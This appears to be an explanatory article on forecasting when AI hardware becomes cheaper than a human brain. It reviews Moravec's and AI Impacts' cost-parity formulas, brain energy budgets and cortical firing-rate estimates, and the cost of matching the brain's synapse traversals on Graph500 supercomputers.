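# When does running AI become cheaper than running a human brain? The brain-energy and signalling argument and its assumptions

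## What is the cost-parity argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The cost-parity argument forecasts when an hour of AI work will cost no more than an hour of equivalent human work. A forecaster estimates how much processing a human brain performs each second, finds what that much processing costs on a computer, and extends the trend in computer prices to predict the year in which the computer becomes cheaper than the person.

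The roboticist Hans Moravec first wrote up a version of the argument in 1974. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled counting the switching operations in a brain, comparing them with switching in computer circuits, and arriving at about a trillion operations per second. The computers then available to AI researchers managed a million. But the price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, so a large enough budget might close the gap. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the shortfall at a factor of one million and argued that ten years could be enough to make it up. Moravec (1998) later made the cost condition explicit in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, writing that human-like machines will make economic sense "only when they cost less than humans". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998)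 followed the same steps in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, moving from the brain's processing power to the date when hardware would match it, and then to ways of creating the software.

### The units

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's axon, a branching fibre that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synapse traversal. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimates that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, so a single spike produces thousands of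 synapse traversals.

Engineers usually rate computers in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. Moravec used an older unit, millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a very large network, which depends more on moving information than on arithmetic. *Brain performance in TEPS*, a calculation by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI timelines, treats a spike crossing a synapse as the brain's counterpart of following one link. The group chose this measure because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication and researchers can count them, whereas nobody knows in detail which "operations" a brain performs.

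Watts measure the rate of energy use, while joules and watt-hours measure the amount used. One joule is one watt for one second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an hour of thought uses about 20 watt-hours, or 72,000 joules. A 1,000-watt server draws fifty times as much power, but if it did that hour's work in one minute, it would use only about 17 watt-hours.

### Processing, energy and cost

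A machine can match a brain in processing, in energy or in cost, and forecasts often slide from one to another. Processing parity means performing as many operations per second as a brain. Energy parity means doing the same work on no more energy. Suppose that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts and that its owner, a bookkeeper, earns $30 an hour. Each of these invented machines does an hour of the bookkeeper's work in an hour:

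| Machine | Operations per second | Power | Cost per hour | Parity reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 W | $2,000 | Processing only |
| Rented server | 10¹³ | 1,000 W | $3 | Cost only |
| Experimental low-power chip | 10¹³ | 10 W | $500 | Energy only |

An employer would choose the server, although it has a hundredth of the brain's processing speed and uses fifty times the energy.

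None of these machines counts as human-level hardware. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines the term as hardware that performs as many computations as a human brain in the same time, at no greater cost. The definition excludes software, so hardware could meet it even with nothing useful to run.

In 1998, Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to exceed the brain's processing power within a decade, but he expected nobody to use them as substitute people, because machines worth tens of millions of dollars had more valuable uses. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that energy use made thinking computers unlikely in the near term. He estimated that a computer with the brain's capacity would draw a trillion times the brain's power, and that engineers would need about 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, replied that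 it is a mistake to assume a human and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task. Even if Krauss's arithmetic were right, it could be used to estimate only when the low-power chip in the table will arrive, and the date for the rented server would remain open.

### The formula

Let C be the price-performance of computers today, in FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. Let R be the factor by which it grows each year, so that R = 1.26 means 26% more computing per dollar every year. After T years a dollar buys C × Rᵀ. Let H be the price-performance at which a brain's worth of processing costs no more than a person. Setting C × Rᵀ equal to H and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

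T = log(H/C) / log(R)

H depends on two estimates, the brain's computing speed in FLOP/s and a person's hourly wage. To convert the wage into a hardware budget, AI Impacts assumed that a person costs $100 an hour and a computer lasts three years. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so a buyer could spend $2.6 million on the machine before it cost more per hour than the person. Dividing the brain's estimated FLOP/s by $2.6 million gives H. This calculation assumes that the machine does paid work day and night. A person working forty hours a week would earn only about $620,000 over those three years, and using that as the budget would make H about four times as high.

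Round numbers show how the formula behaves. Take a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a budget of $1 million, so that H is 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. Let today's hardware deliver 10⁷ and let R be 1.26, which compounds to a tenfold gain in ten years. Computers then fall short by a factor of 100, and

T = log(100) / log(1.26) ≈ 2 / 0.1 = 20 years.

The answer becomes 30 years if the brain needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and ten years if 10¹⁴ is enough. A tenfold error in H moves the date by as long as prices take to fall tenfold, however near or far the date is. If R is 1.78, a tenfold gain every four years, the original answer shrinks to eight years and a tenfold error in H moves it by only four.

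When prices fall quickly, the method can therefore tolerate rough estimates. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used a rough empirical rule to convert Moravec's MIPS into FLOP/s, and accepted the imprecision because a tenfold error would shift the date by only about four years. But the uncertainty about the brain is much larger than tenfold. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for running a software copy of a human brain, depending on how much biological detail the copy includes. That range corresponds to 60 years of progress if prices fall tenfold every four years, or 150 years if they fall tenfold every ten. Grace lists the levels of detail that specialists at a workshop thought most plausible, and even these range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

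In 2017, AI Impacts put ranges into the formula and estimated that cost parity was somewhere between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. Both ends assume the slowest growth rate the group considered, 16% a year. At its fastest rate, 78%, the upper end falls from 41 years to about ten and a half.

### The assumptions

A date from this formula is a date for cheap machine workers only if all of the following hold:

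- Researchers can count the brain's processing in the units that describe computers.
- That count sets how much processing a machine needs for the same work.
- Computing keeps getting cheaper at something like its past rate.
- The necessary software arrives no later than the hardware.
- A human wage is the right price to beat.

Brains do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain depends on how its activity is converted into equivalent operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but acknowledges that there is "no canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does. The price also depends on which capacity is measured. At 2015 prices, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated that hardware matching a brain would cost less than ten cents an hour for storage,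 $4,700 to $170,000 an hour for communication, and anywhere from $2 to $700 billion an hour for arithmetic. These figures cannot simply be added, because a machine bought for communication also provides arithmetic.

Even if the estimate of the brain's computation is right, a machine may not need the same amount. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge requires when the only bridge available for study is made of steel. The study might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not that 50,000 are too few. A sound estimate of the brain therefore gives a date by which hardware should suffice, though the true date could be much earlier. The date could also differ from job to job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, often take several orders of magnitude more computation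 than mathematics or logic, which people find hard. If that is right, a single figure for the whole brain sets the date for much desk work too late.

The price trend has not been steady either. AI Impacts found a tenfold improvement about every four years over the long run, but only every 10 to 16 years in the years before 2017. At that slower rate, the eight-year wait in the invented example above would become 20 to 32 years.

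Critics most often attack the assumption about software, and some later forecasts estimate its probability separately. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a 60% probability that the algorithms for AGI will be invented, before considering whether running them would cost less than $25 an hour.

Forecasters have disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the wage to compare against, though it looks like the easiest number to supply. Moravec set the threshold at "brains" that cost about $1,000. Grace thought somebody would build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million, and pointed out that a $1,000 machine working forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far below any wage it would compete with. This difference alone moves the forecast date by a bit over a decade. Grace's reasoning seems better, at least if the machine can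 do the person's job.

Wages may also move once machines compete for the work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every job, and finds that pay settles at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. For work that people and machines both do, pay adjusts until it equals that cost. The paper also distinguishes what computers could do from what is worth giving them, and some jobs may stay with people because computing power has other uses. If so, competition would start when AI undercuts today's wage, but human work would not necessarily end then.

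### Why the date seemed important

Grace was interested in the date because it is unclear how the brain works. If the brain relies on fairly easy algorithmic ideas, whoever first assembles enough hardware and tries something brain-like could get human-level AI more or less at once. But if it depends on algorithmic secrets that no affordable amount of hardware can replace, the date is "basically irrelevant". Grace thought the truth probably lay between these extremes, with hardware and software both helping. Anyone who gives the easy-algorithms case some weight should regard the arrival of human-level hardware as a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to arrive.

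John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, took nearly the opposite view. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so the date of human-level AI could not be predicted. If McCarthy was right, the formula may correctly predict when the hardware will be available but be no help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

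Moravec's evidence against this view was that machine vision, speech recognition and the reading of printed text had all improved as researchers got faster computers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected to the sample. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress there was limited by processor speed, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs contained. Faster chips gave no particular reason to expect progress on those problems. The objection is a good one, and Moravec only partly answered it. He called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

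Moravec then offered Hanson a toy model. A workstation costs $100,000 a year and runs at 100 MIPS, human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of one million, so workstations reach human performance in year 20, which matches the formula with R = 2. If funders dismiss all but ten researchers and give each of the ten a $10-million-a-year machine, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then. He added that few uses would justify spending $10 million a year on one AI, so the first such machine would arrive several years before an affordable one.

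Grace noted that if human-level hardware arrived without human-level AI, forecasters could rule out the idea that hardware is all that matters, and should expect a longer wait. AI Impacts drew a mild version of that conclusion in 2017. It thought there was a fair chance that the hardware had already arrived, and took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence against hardware being so important.

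## How does the brain spend its energy, and how many signals can it afford?

The cost-parity formula requires a figure for how much processing a brain does each second, and one way to get it is to count the brain's signals. Counting them directly is hard because electrodes sample only a few neurons. The most active neurons are also the easiest to find, so recordings tend to overstate the average. The brain's energy use provides a separate check. Every spike uses energy, and researchers can measure how much energy the brain uses in total, so that total limits how many spikes there can be.

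### Where 20 watts comes from

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses an average of 116 watts. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* collects estimates that assign a fifth of the body's total to the brain, which gives 20 to 23 watts. That share is based on oxygen consumption. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022) report in *Synapses* that a typical 1.4-kilogram brain consumes 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, out of 250 for a resting 70-kilogram body. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses 17 watts, the figure that Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) use in *The metabolic costs of cognition*.

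Measuring glucose use gives a slightly higher estimate. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults, which would release 20 watts if the brain fully oxidized all of it. But Faria-Pereira and Morais report that 8 to 15% of the glucose is not fully oxidized. That accounts for most of the difference. Age matters more than the choice of method. In infants, the brain uses close to half of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

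These figures measure how fast the brain uses glucose, which its cells convert into ATP, the molecule that powers nearly everything else they do. One glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP molecules, each of which releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules inside a cell. The ATP carries about half of the glucose's energy, and the rest becomes heat. Twenty watts of glucose therefore supplies about ten watts of ATP, and a calculation that confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of two.

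The brain also uses much of its 20 watts for things other than signalling. Grey matter contains the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses, while white matter consists mainly of long insulated axons. Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% of grey matter's energy to signalling but only 18% of white matter's. The rest goes to keeping neurons ready to fire and to the basic upkeep that any living tissue needs. Energy use per gram also varies across the brain. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* lists 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for the mammalian neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, compared with 21 for the whole brain.

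### Counting ions

Most of the energy used in signalling goes to moving ions. A resting neuron keeps its interior about 70 millivolts below its surroundings (the resting potential), with little sodium and plenty of potassium inside. Spikes and signals arriving at synapses open channels that let sodium in, and proteins in the membrane then have to pump it out again. Each pump cycle moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and uses one ATP molecule (Karbowski 2014, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*). Dividing the number of sodium ions that enter during a signal by three therefore gives the number of ATP molecules needed to pump them out, which accounts for most of the energy the signal uses.

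Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy used for signalling in the rat. They began with the spike and treated the neuron's membrane as a capacitor, a device that stores charge. The average neuron in the rat's cortex has about four centimetres of axon within the grey matter, and the axon is 0.3 micrometres thick. Raising the voltage across this membrane by 100 millivolts takes 236 million sodium ions. The cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, raise the minimum to 288 million ions per spike.

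Real spikes need more sodium than the minimum because potassium starts to leave the cell while sodium is still entering, and the two currents partly cancel. Alan Hodgkin had estimated from the squid giant axon that this overlap quadruples the sodium required. Attwell and Laughlin used this factor of four to estimate that 1.15 billion sodium ions enter per spike, and that pumping them out takes 384 million ATP molecules.

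Attwell and Laughlin then estimated the energy used at synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse may release a vesicle, a packet of about 4,000 molecules of the chemical messenger glutamate. In response, the receiving cell lets in about 400,000 sodium ions, and pumping them out takes 137,000 ATP. Recycling the glutamate takes another 11,000, and removing the calcium that triggered the release takes 12,000. Smaller items bring the total to 164,000 ATP per vesicle. A rat neuron's spike reaches about 8,000 synapses, and they assumed that a quarter of these release a vesicle. The 2,000 vesicles use 328 million ATP, bringing the total for the spike to about 710 million.

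Each neuron and its supporting cell use 444 million ATP molecules a second to maintain their resting potentials between spikes. At four spikes a second, signalling uses 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute in total. Housekeeping uses about 10 more, which brings the sum to about 40, in the middle of the 33 to 50 range measured in rats.

The estimate agrees with the measurements partly because of the firing rate chosen. Neurons recorded in freely moving rats averaged from 1.5 to 4 spikes a second, and Attwell and Laughlin used the highest figure, arguing that laboratory conditions gave the animals little to respond to. At 1.5 spikes a second, the same calculation gives a total of about 24, well below the measurements.

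### Lennie's estimate for the human cortex

Lennie asked the reverse question of how often neurons in the human cortex can fire, given the energy each spike uses and the energy the cortex consumes.

Human cortical neurons resemble those of rats but are larger and more widely spaced. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 40,000 neurons and 700 million synapses, or about 17,500 synapses per neuron. Each neuron's axon and dendrites are about 2.5 times as long as a rat neuron's. Lennie scaled up the rat energy estimates to match these differences and assumed that half the synapses respond to each spike. On this basis, a human spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rat figure. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of this energy, the axon for 33%, releasing and recycling glutamate for 9%, and the dendrites for 6%.

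The rest is a subtraction followed by a division:

1. The human cortex weighs about 475 grams, and brain scans show that it consumes 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose, it has 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute to spend.
2. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pump receives 1.7 × 10²¹.
3. Resting potentials in neurons and their supporting cells use 1.3 × 10²¹ of that.
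4. The remaining 3.9 × 10²⁰, about an eighth of the cortex's supply, is available for spikes.
5. The cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, and the pump spends 2.2 billion ATP on each spike. Dividing by both, and by 60 seconds, gives 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

That is one spike every six seconds. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) notes that Lennie divides by 2.2 billion after giving the energy use as 2.4 billion, and calls the difference a small error. The difference appears to be deliberate, because the lower number omits glutamate release and recycling, which Lennie's budget lists separately from the pump's work.

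An average this low means that few neurons can be highly active at the same time. Lennie defined a strong signal as ten spikes in a fifth of a second. If all the other neurons stayed silent, the available energy would support that signal in one of every 312 cortical neurons. Neurons in monkeys performing a task can briefly reach 100 spikes a second, but the whole cortex would need 79 times its normal energy to fire at that rate.

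The weak point is the third step, which calculates the energy left for spikes by subtracting one large uncertain number from another, so modest errors in either have a large effect. Published values for the pump's share run from 40% to 60% of the cortex's energy. At 40% almost nothing is left for spikes and the rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second, while at 60% it rises to 0.30. Raising glucose consumption to the highest published value gives 0.51 spikes a second. Changes to the anatomical assumptions matter less, with a rate of 0.23 if the density of neurons is halved and 0.26 if the axons and dendrites are a quarter thicker.

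Lennie also combined several assumptions that all raise the estimated firing rate: less reliable synapses, thicker fibres with some insulation, higher glucose consumption and a pump share of 60%. Together they gave 0.94 spikes a second.

### The energy of one synaptic event

The same figures give the cost of a single successful transmission, in which one spike reaches one synapse and the receiving neuron responds. If half of 17,500 synapses respond, each spike produces 8,750 successes. The currents in the receiving neurons cost 1.2 billion ATP, and release and recycling add 0.21 billion. Therefore:

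1.41 × 10⁹ ATP / 8,750 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁵ ATP per event

1.6 × 10⁵ ATP × 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

The result is about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This is close to the 164,000 ATP per vesicle in the rat budget because Lennie assumed that individual synapses use the same amount of energy in both species. The complete spike uses 2.4 billion ATP, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Dividing that by the 8,750 successes, so that each includes its share of the axon's energy use, raises the energy per event to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

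These figures are marginal, counting only the energy that one more signal would require. The average, which includes all the energy the cortex uses, is much higher. The cortex burns 44% of the brain's glucose, or almost nine watts. At 0.16 spikes a second, its neurons produce about 2.7 × 10¹³ successful events each second, so each event corresponds to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules of fuel, about 25 times the marginal figure. A comparison with a computer chip should use the average if the chip's power includes its idle power.

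Independent data on synapses suggest a similar limit. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and finds 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per synapse per second. If all this energy went to signals, with half the synapses responding, Lennie's estimates of the energy used per signal would allow neurons to average 1.2 to 2 spikes a second. The true rate must be lower because some energy goes to upkeep.

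### Cheaper spikes and costlier synapses

The factor of four from the squid is wrong for mammals. In 2009 Carter and Bean measured the sodium entering pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and found only 1.24 times the theoretical minimum. Alle and colleagues found 1.3 times the minimum in axons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In mammals most of the sodium enters before much potassium leaves, so little of the charge cancels.

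*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) applied the new factor to the rat energy budget. The estimated share of signalling energy used by spikes fell from 47% to 21%, while the share used by currents in receiving neurons rose from 34% to 50%. The predicted total also fell to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, below the measured range of 33 to 50. Howarth and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the shortfall was uncertainty about housekeeping energy use.

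The table gives the main energy budgets as shares of all the energy used in grey matter, so that they can be compared. "Spikes" is the energy used to send a pulse along the neuron, and "synapses" is the energy used for everything that happens when the pulse arrives.

| Budget | Spikes | Synapses | Resting potentials | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin, rat | 35% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
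| Lennie, human cortex | 6% | 8% | 38% | 48% |
| Howarth and colleagues, rat | 16% | 44% | 15% | 25% |
| Jamadar and colleagues, grey matter | 9% | 61% | 20% | 11% |

Lennie's budget leaves about 14% of the energy for spikes and synapses together, while the others leave 60% or more. Part of the difference may be real, since human neurons are larger and have more membrane to maintain. But Lennie relied on the finding that blocking the pump halves energy use, which came from whole brains and from slices that mixed grey and white matter. Attwell and Laughlin drew on the same kind of experiment and concluded that housekeeping takes only a quarter of the energy in grey matter. If that is also true of people, the pump uses 75% of the human cortex's energy, a share outside the range Lennie tested, and the sustainable rate rises from 0.16 to about 0.5 spikes a second.

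Replacing the factor of four with 1.24 in Lennie's calculation, and changing nothing else, raises the rate to only 0.23 spikes a second, because most of the energy for a human spike is used at synapses. The division of energy between signalling and upkeep matters far more. If 70% of the cortex's ATP goes to signals, as in Jamadar and colleagues' budget for grey matter, Lennie's original estimate of the energy per spike allows 0.87 spikes a second. In 2018, Yu and colleagues inferred a rate of about 1.2 from human brain scans.

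All of these rates are for the cortex, which holds 19 billion of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Howarth and colleagues estimate that a rat granule cell firing three times a second uses 132 million ATP a second in total. A rat cortical neuron uses more than twice that just to maintain its resting potential. Granule cells use so little energy because they are tiny and receive only about four excitatory inputs each. A firing rate that the cortex's energy supply could not sustain may therefore be ordinary in the cerebellum, and a forecaster who applies the cortical rate to all 100 billion neurons is also assuming that neurons outside the cortex fire at that rate.

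### How much of the energy goes to computation?

William Levy and Victoria Calvert sorted a neuron's energy use by purpose, into computation and communication, whereas an energy budget sorts it by part of the cell. In their account, a neuron computes when it combines its inputs into an estimate of a hidden quantity, and it expresses that estimate in the time between one spike and the next. They count the energy needed to reverse the incoming synaptic currents as computation. They count the energy used to send the result to other neurons as communication, which includes producing the spike, maintaining the axon's resting potential and recycling vesicles.

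On this definition, the cortex uses very little energy for computation. Levy and Calvert's *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* assigns 0.1 watts of ATP to computation and 3.5 watts to communication. The 0.1 watts is half a percent of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain, but this slightly understates computation's share, because the 20 watts is measured in glucose rather than ATP.

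The estimated split between communication and computation has changed with the accounting. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to one. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), an earlier version of the later work, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20 to one. If Lennie's figures are divided in the same way, with the currents in receiving neurons counted as computation, those currents use about 0.3 watts of ATP at 0.16 spikes a second, three times Levy and Calvert's final figure.

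*Brain power*, a commentary by Balasubramanian (2021), calls computation a "more subtle concept" than communication. Carrying an image unchanged along the optic nerve is plainly communication, while a cell in the visual cortex that signals a horizontal bar has computed something. The commentary points out that the energy-intensive processes in earlier budgets count as communication only within Levy and Calvert's framework. It also discusses a third category that the ratio of communication to computation leaves out. Levy and Calvert estimate that 27% of the cortex's power goes to growing synapses and transporting materials to them, which Balasubramanian links to learning.

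Other definitions of computation are reasonable. Whether a synapse releases its vesicle helps determine how strongly one neuron influences another, and the corresponding step in an artificial neural network is a multiplication, which an engineer would call arithmetic. If releasing and recycling vesicles counted as computation, the ratio would fall without any change in the biology. The 0.1 watts is best read as the power used by one clearly specified operation. Comparing it with the full power of a computer, which also spends energy moving data, would be a mistake.

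Levy and Calvert also find that the neuron performs that operation 10⁸ times less efficiently than physics allows. They argue that the neuron is still close to optimal once the energy used for communication is included. As a test, they predict in two ways how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, and get 2,500 and 2,000. This agreement gives their definition some support but does not rule out the alternatives.

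### Effort and the average firing rate

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a goal-directed task raises the brain's glucose use by about 5%, or less than one watt. A firing rate calculated from resting energy use should therefore also be roughly right for a brain at work. Most of the brain's energy goes to maintenance and to activity that continues with or without a task, such as consolidating memories.

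Energy use can change more within a single region. In one experiment described by Faria-Pereira and Morais, stimulating the visual cortex raised its ATP production by 12 to 17%. Lennie cites a rise of about 50% in glucose use between darkness and a rich, flickering display, but calculates that even in a strongly stimulated visual cortex, only between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 is active at any moment. Regions less involved in a task become relatively less active, and *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (Larios, Sullere and Gu, 2025) reports that total blood flow to the brain stays constant while its distribution shifts. The average for the whole cortex therefore applies about equally well whether a person is solving a hard problem or staring out of a window.

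The average firing rate cannot be very high. Attwell and Laughlin suggested, based on recordings, that primate neurons might fire about nine times a second. By Lennie's best estimates, if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Under the assumptions that allow the most firing, that threshold rises to 3.1, which Sandberg takes as the brain's upper limit but describes as probably optimistic. AI Impacts reached a lower maximum of 1.3 by assuming that the cortex spent all its energy on signals, which would raise Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second about eightfold.

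The energy evidence supports an average of roughly 0.16 to 1.2 spikes per second for each neuron in the human cortex. The upper part of that range seems more likely, because Lennie's lower figure depends on a housekeeping share of energy use that later budgets do not support. The sevenfold uncertainty carries over to any count of synapse traversals, because the count multiplies each spike by the same number of synapses.

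## What does it cost a computer to match the brain's synapse traversals?

In 2015 AI Impacts compared the brain's internal communication with a computer's by likening a spike crossing a synapse to a computer following a link. The group estimated how many synapse traversals a brain makes each second, calculated what the same rate would cost on a supercomputer, and forecast when that cost would fall below $100 an hour.

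### The benchmark

TEPS scores come from Graph500, a ranking of computers that began in 2010. The older TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how well they handle very large datasets. The two lists can have different leaders. Jackson (2012), in *World's Most Powerful Big Data Machines Charted on Graph 500*, reported that a new Cray machine had taken first place on the TOP500 while Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led Graph500.

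The test has four steps:

1. A program generates a random network of nodes joined by links, with 32 links per node on average.
2. The computer loads the network into memory.
3. Starting from a random node, the computer carries out a breadth-first search. It visits all the node's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and continues until it has reached every node it can.
4. It repeats the search from 63 other starting nodes.

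The score for one search is the number of links in the searched part of the network divided by the time taken. RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) explains that the final figure is the harmonic mean of the 64 scores, an average that gives slow searches extra weight. The search involves almost no arithmetic, but it is slow because the next node could be anywhere in memory. A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate machines, so the next node is probably in a different one.

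AI Impacts chose to measure communication partly because spikes are easy to count and partly because communication tends to limit large computers. A computer with twice as many processors needs more than twice as many connections to keep data moving quickly between them. The brain also devotes much of its mass and energy to axons. In 2015 AI Impacts could infer only that communication took at least a tenth of the brain's energy. Levy and Calvert later estimated that communication uses far more energy than computation, which strengthens the case that it is a major use of the brain's energy. But AI Impacts acknowledged that a machine with a different design could have a different bottleneck.

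### The 2015 estimate

The estimate for the brain is a single multiplication:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The brain makes 18 trillion to 640 trillion synapse traversals a second. Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate. The energy evidence supports 0.16 to 1.2 spikes a second for the cortex, and applying those rates to every synapse narrows the range to between 29 trillion and 384 trillion traversals a second.

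AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* took the eight highest-scoring computers on Graph500 and found purchase prices for five of them. It spread each price over five years and added the cost of electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, a rate some industrial users in Canada paid. A GTEPS is a billion TEPS.

| Computer | Score (GTEPS) | Purchase price | Cost per hour | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Adjusted for idle processors |
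|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 14,982 | $50 million | $1,338 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Sequoia | 23,751 | $250 million | $6,098 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| Blue Joule | 1,427 | $55 million | $1,295 | $0.91 | $0.46 |
| K computer | 19,585 | $1 billion | $23,448 | $1.20 | $1.13 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | $390 million | $9,788 | $4.75 | $0.30 |

The adjustment matters most for Tianhe-2, which used only 6% of its processor cores in the test. Mira appears cheapest, but its price was a projection from an unknown source, made before anyone had bought the machine. Sequoia's price came from the laboratory that paid it, so AI Impacts used Sequoia's figure of $0.26 per GTEPS-hour. At that rate, matching the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS costs $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

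These figures leave out buildings, staff and software. They also depend on the five-year lifetime. With the three-year lifetime AI Impacts assumed when it defined human-level hardware, Sequoia's price would be about $0.42.

The forecast required a growth rate, and Graph500 was too new to provide one. The top score had risen more than a thousandfold in the list's first two years and then levelled off, largely because people were testing existing computers for the first time and learning to write better software for the test. AI Impacts therefore borrowed a rate from arithmetic. It found that the top eight computers all delivered roughly one to two GTEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If that ratio stayed constant, TEPS would get cheaper as quickly as FLOP/s, which had improved tenfold about every four years. The time needed to reach $100 an hour is then:

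4 × log(47) ≈ 6.7 years for the low estimate

4 × log(1,700) ≈ 12.9 years for the high estimate

AI Impacts' summary gives this as seven to fourteen years, although its own sum gives seven to thirteen, or 2022 to 2028.

### Is a spike like a link?

The comparison would fail if a spike carried much more information than a computer moves when it follows a link. One researcher at AI Impacts expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two, and a rough calculation supports that. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, so it carries about ten bits. Doubling the precision adds only one bit. A message in the benchmark has to identify a node, which takes 41 bits in a network of two trillion nodes, so the computer probably moves more information per link than the brain does.

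AI Impacts left out signalling inside neurons because it regarded long-distance communication as the likely bottleneck. That seems reasonable for a measure of communication, but it makes the estimate a lower bound on what simulating a brain would take. A dendrite branch that processes its inputs locally, for example, would add to the simulation's arithmetic without adding much traffic between distant parts.

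Many spikes that arrive at a synapse release no transmitter. Lennie assumed that half of a human neuron's synapses respond to each spike, while Attwell and Laughlin assumed a quarter in rats. Counting only successful transmissions would divide the brain's total, and the cost of matching it, by two to four. If the failures are random, a simulation could pick the successful synapses at random and ignore the rest. If they depend on each synapse's recent activity, the computer might have to check every arriving spike, and the original count would be closer to the work required.

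The multiplication also assumes that neurons with many synapses fire as often as those with few. Suppose half the neurons have 9,000 synapses and fire 0.5 times a second, while the other half have 1,000 and fire 1.5 times a second. The averages are 5,000 synapses and one spike a second, and multiplying them gives 5,000 traversals per neuron each second. The true figure is 3,000, because the neurons with more synapses fire less often. AI Impacts assumed that the average firing rate was similar whether taken over neurons or over synapses, and suggested investigating this further. The low cortical firing rate is probably the right one for most of the count, since Lennie's anatomical figures imply about 330 trillion synapses in the cortex alone, slightly more than AI Impacts' highest estimate for the whole brain.

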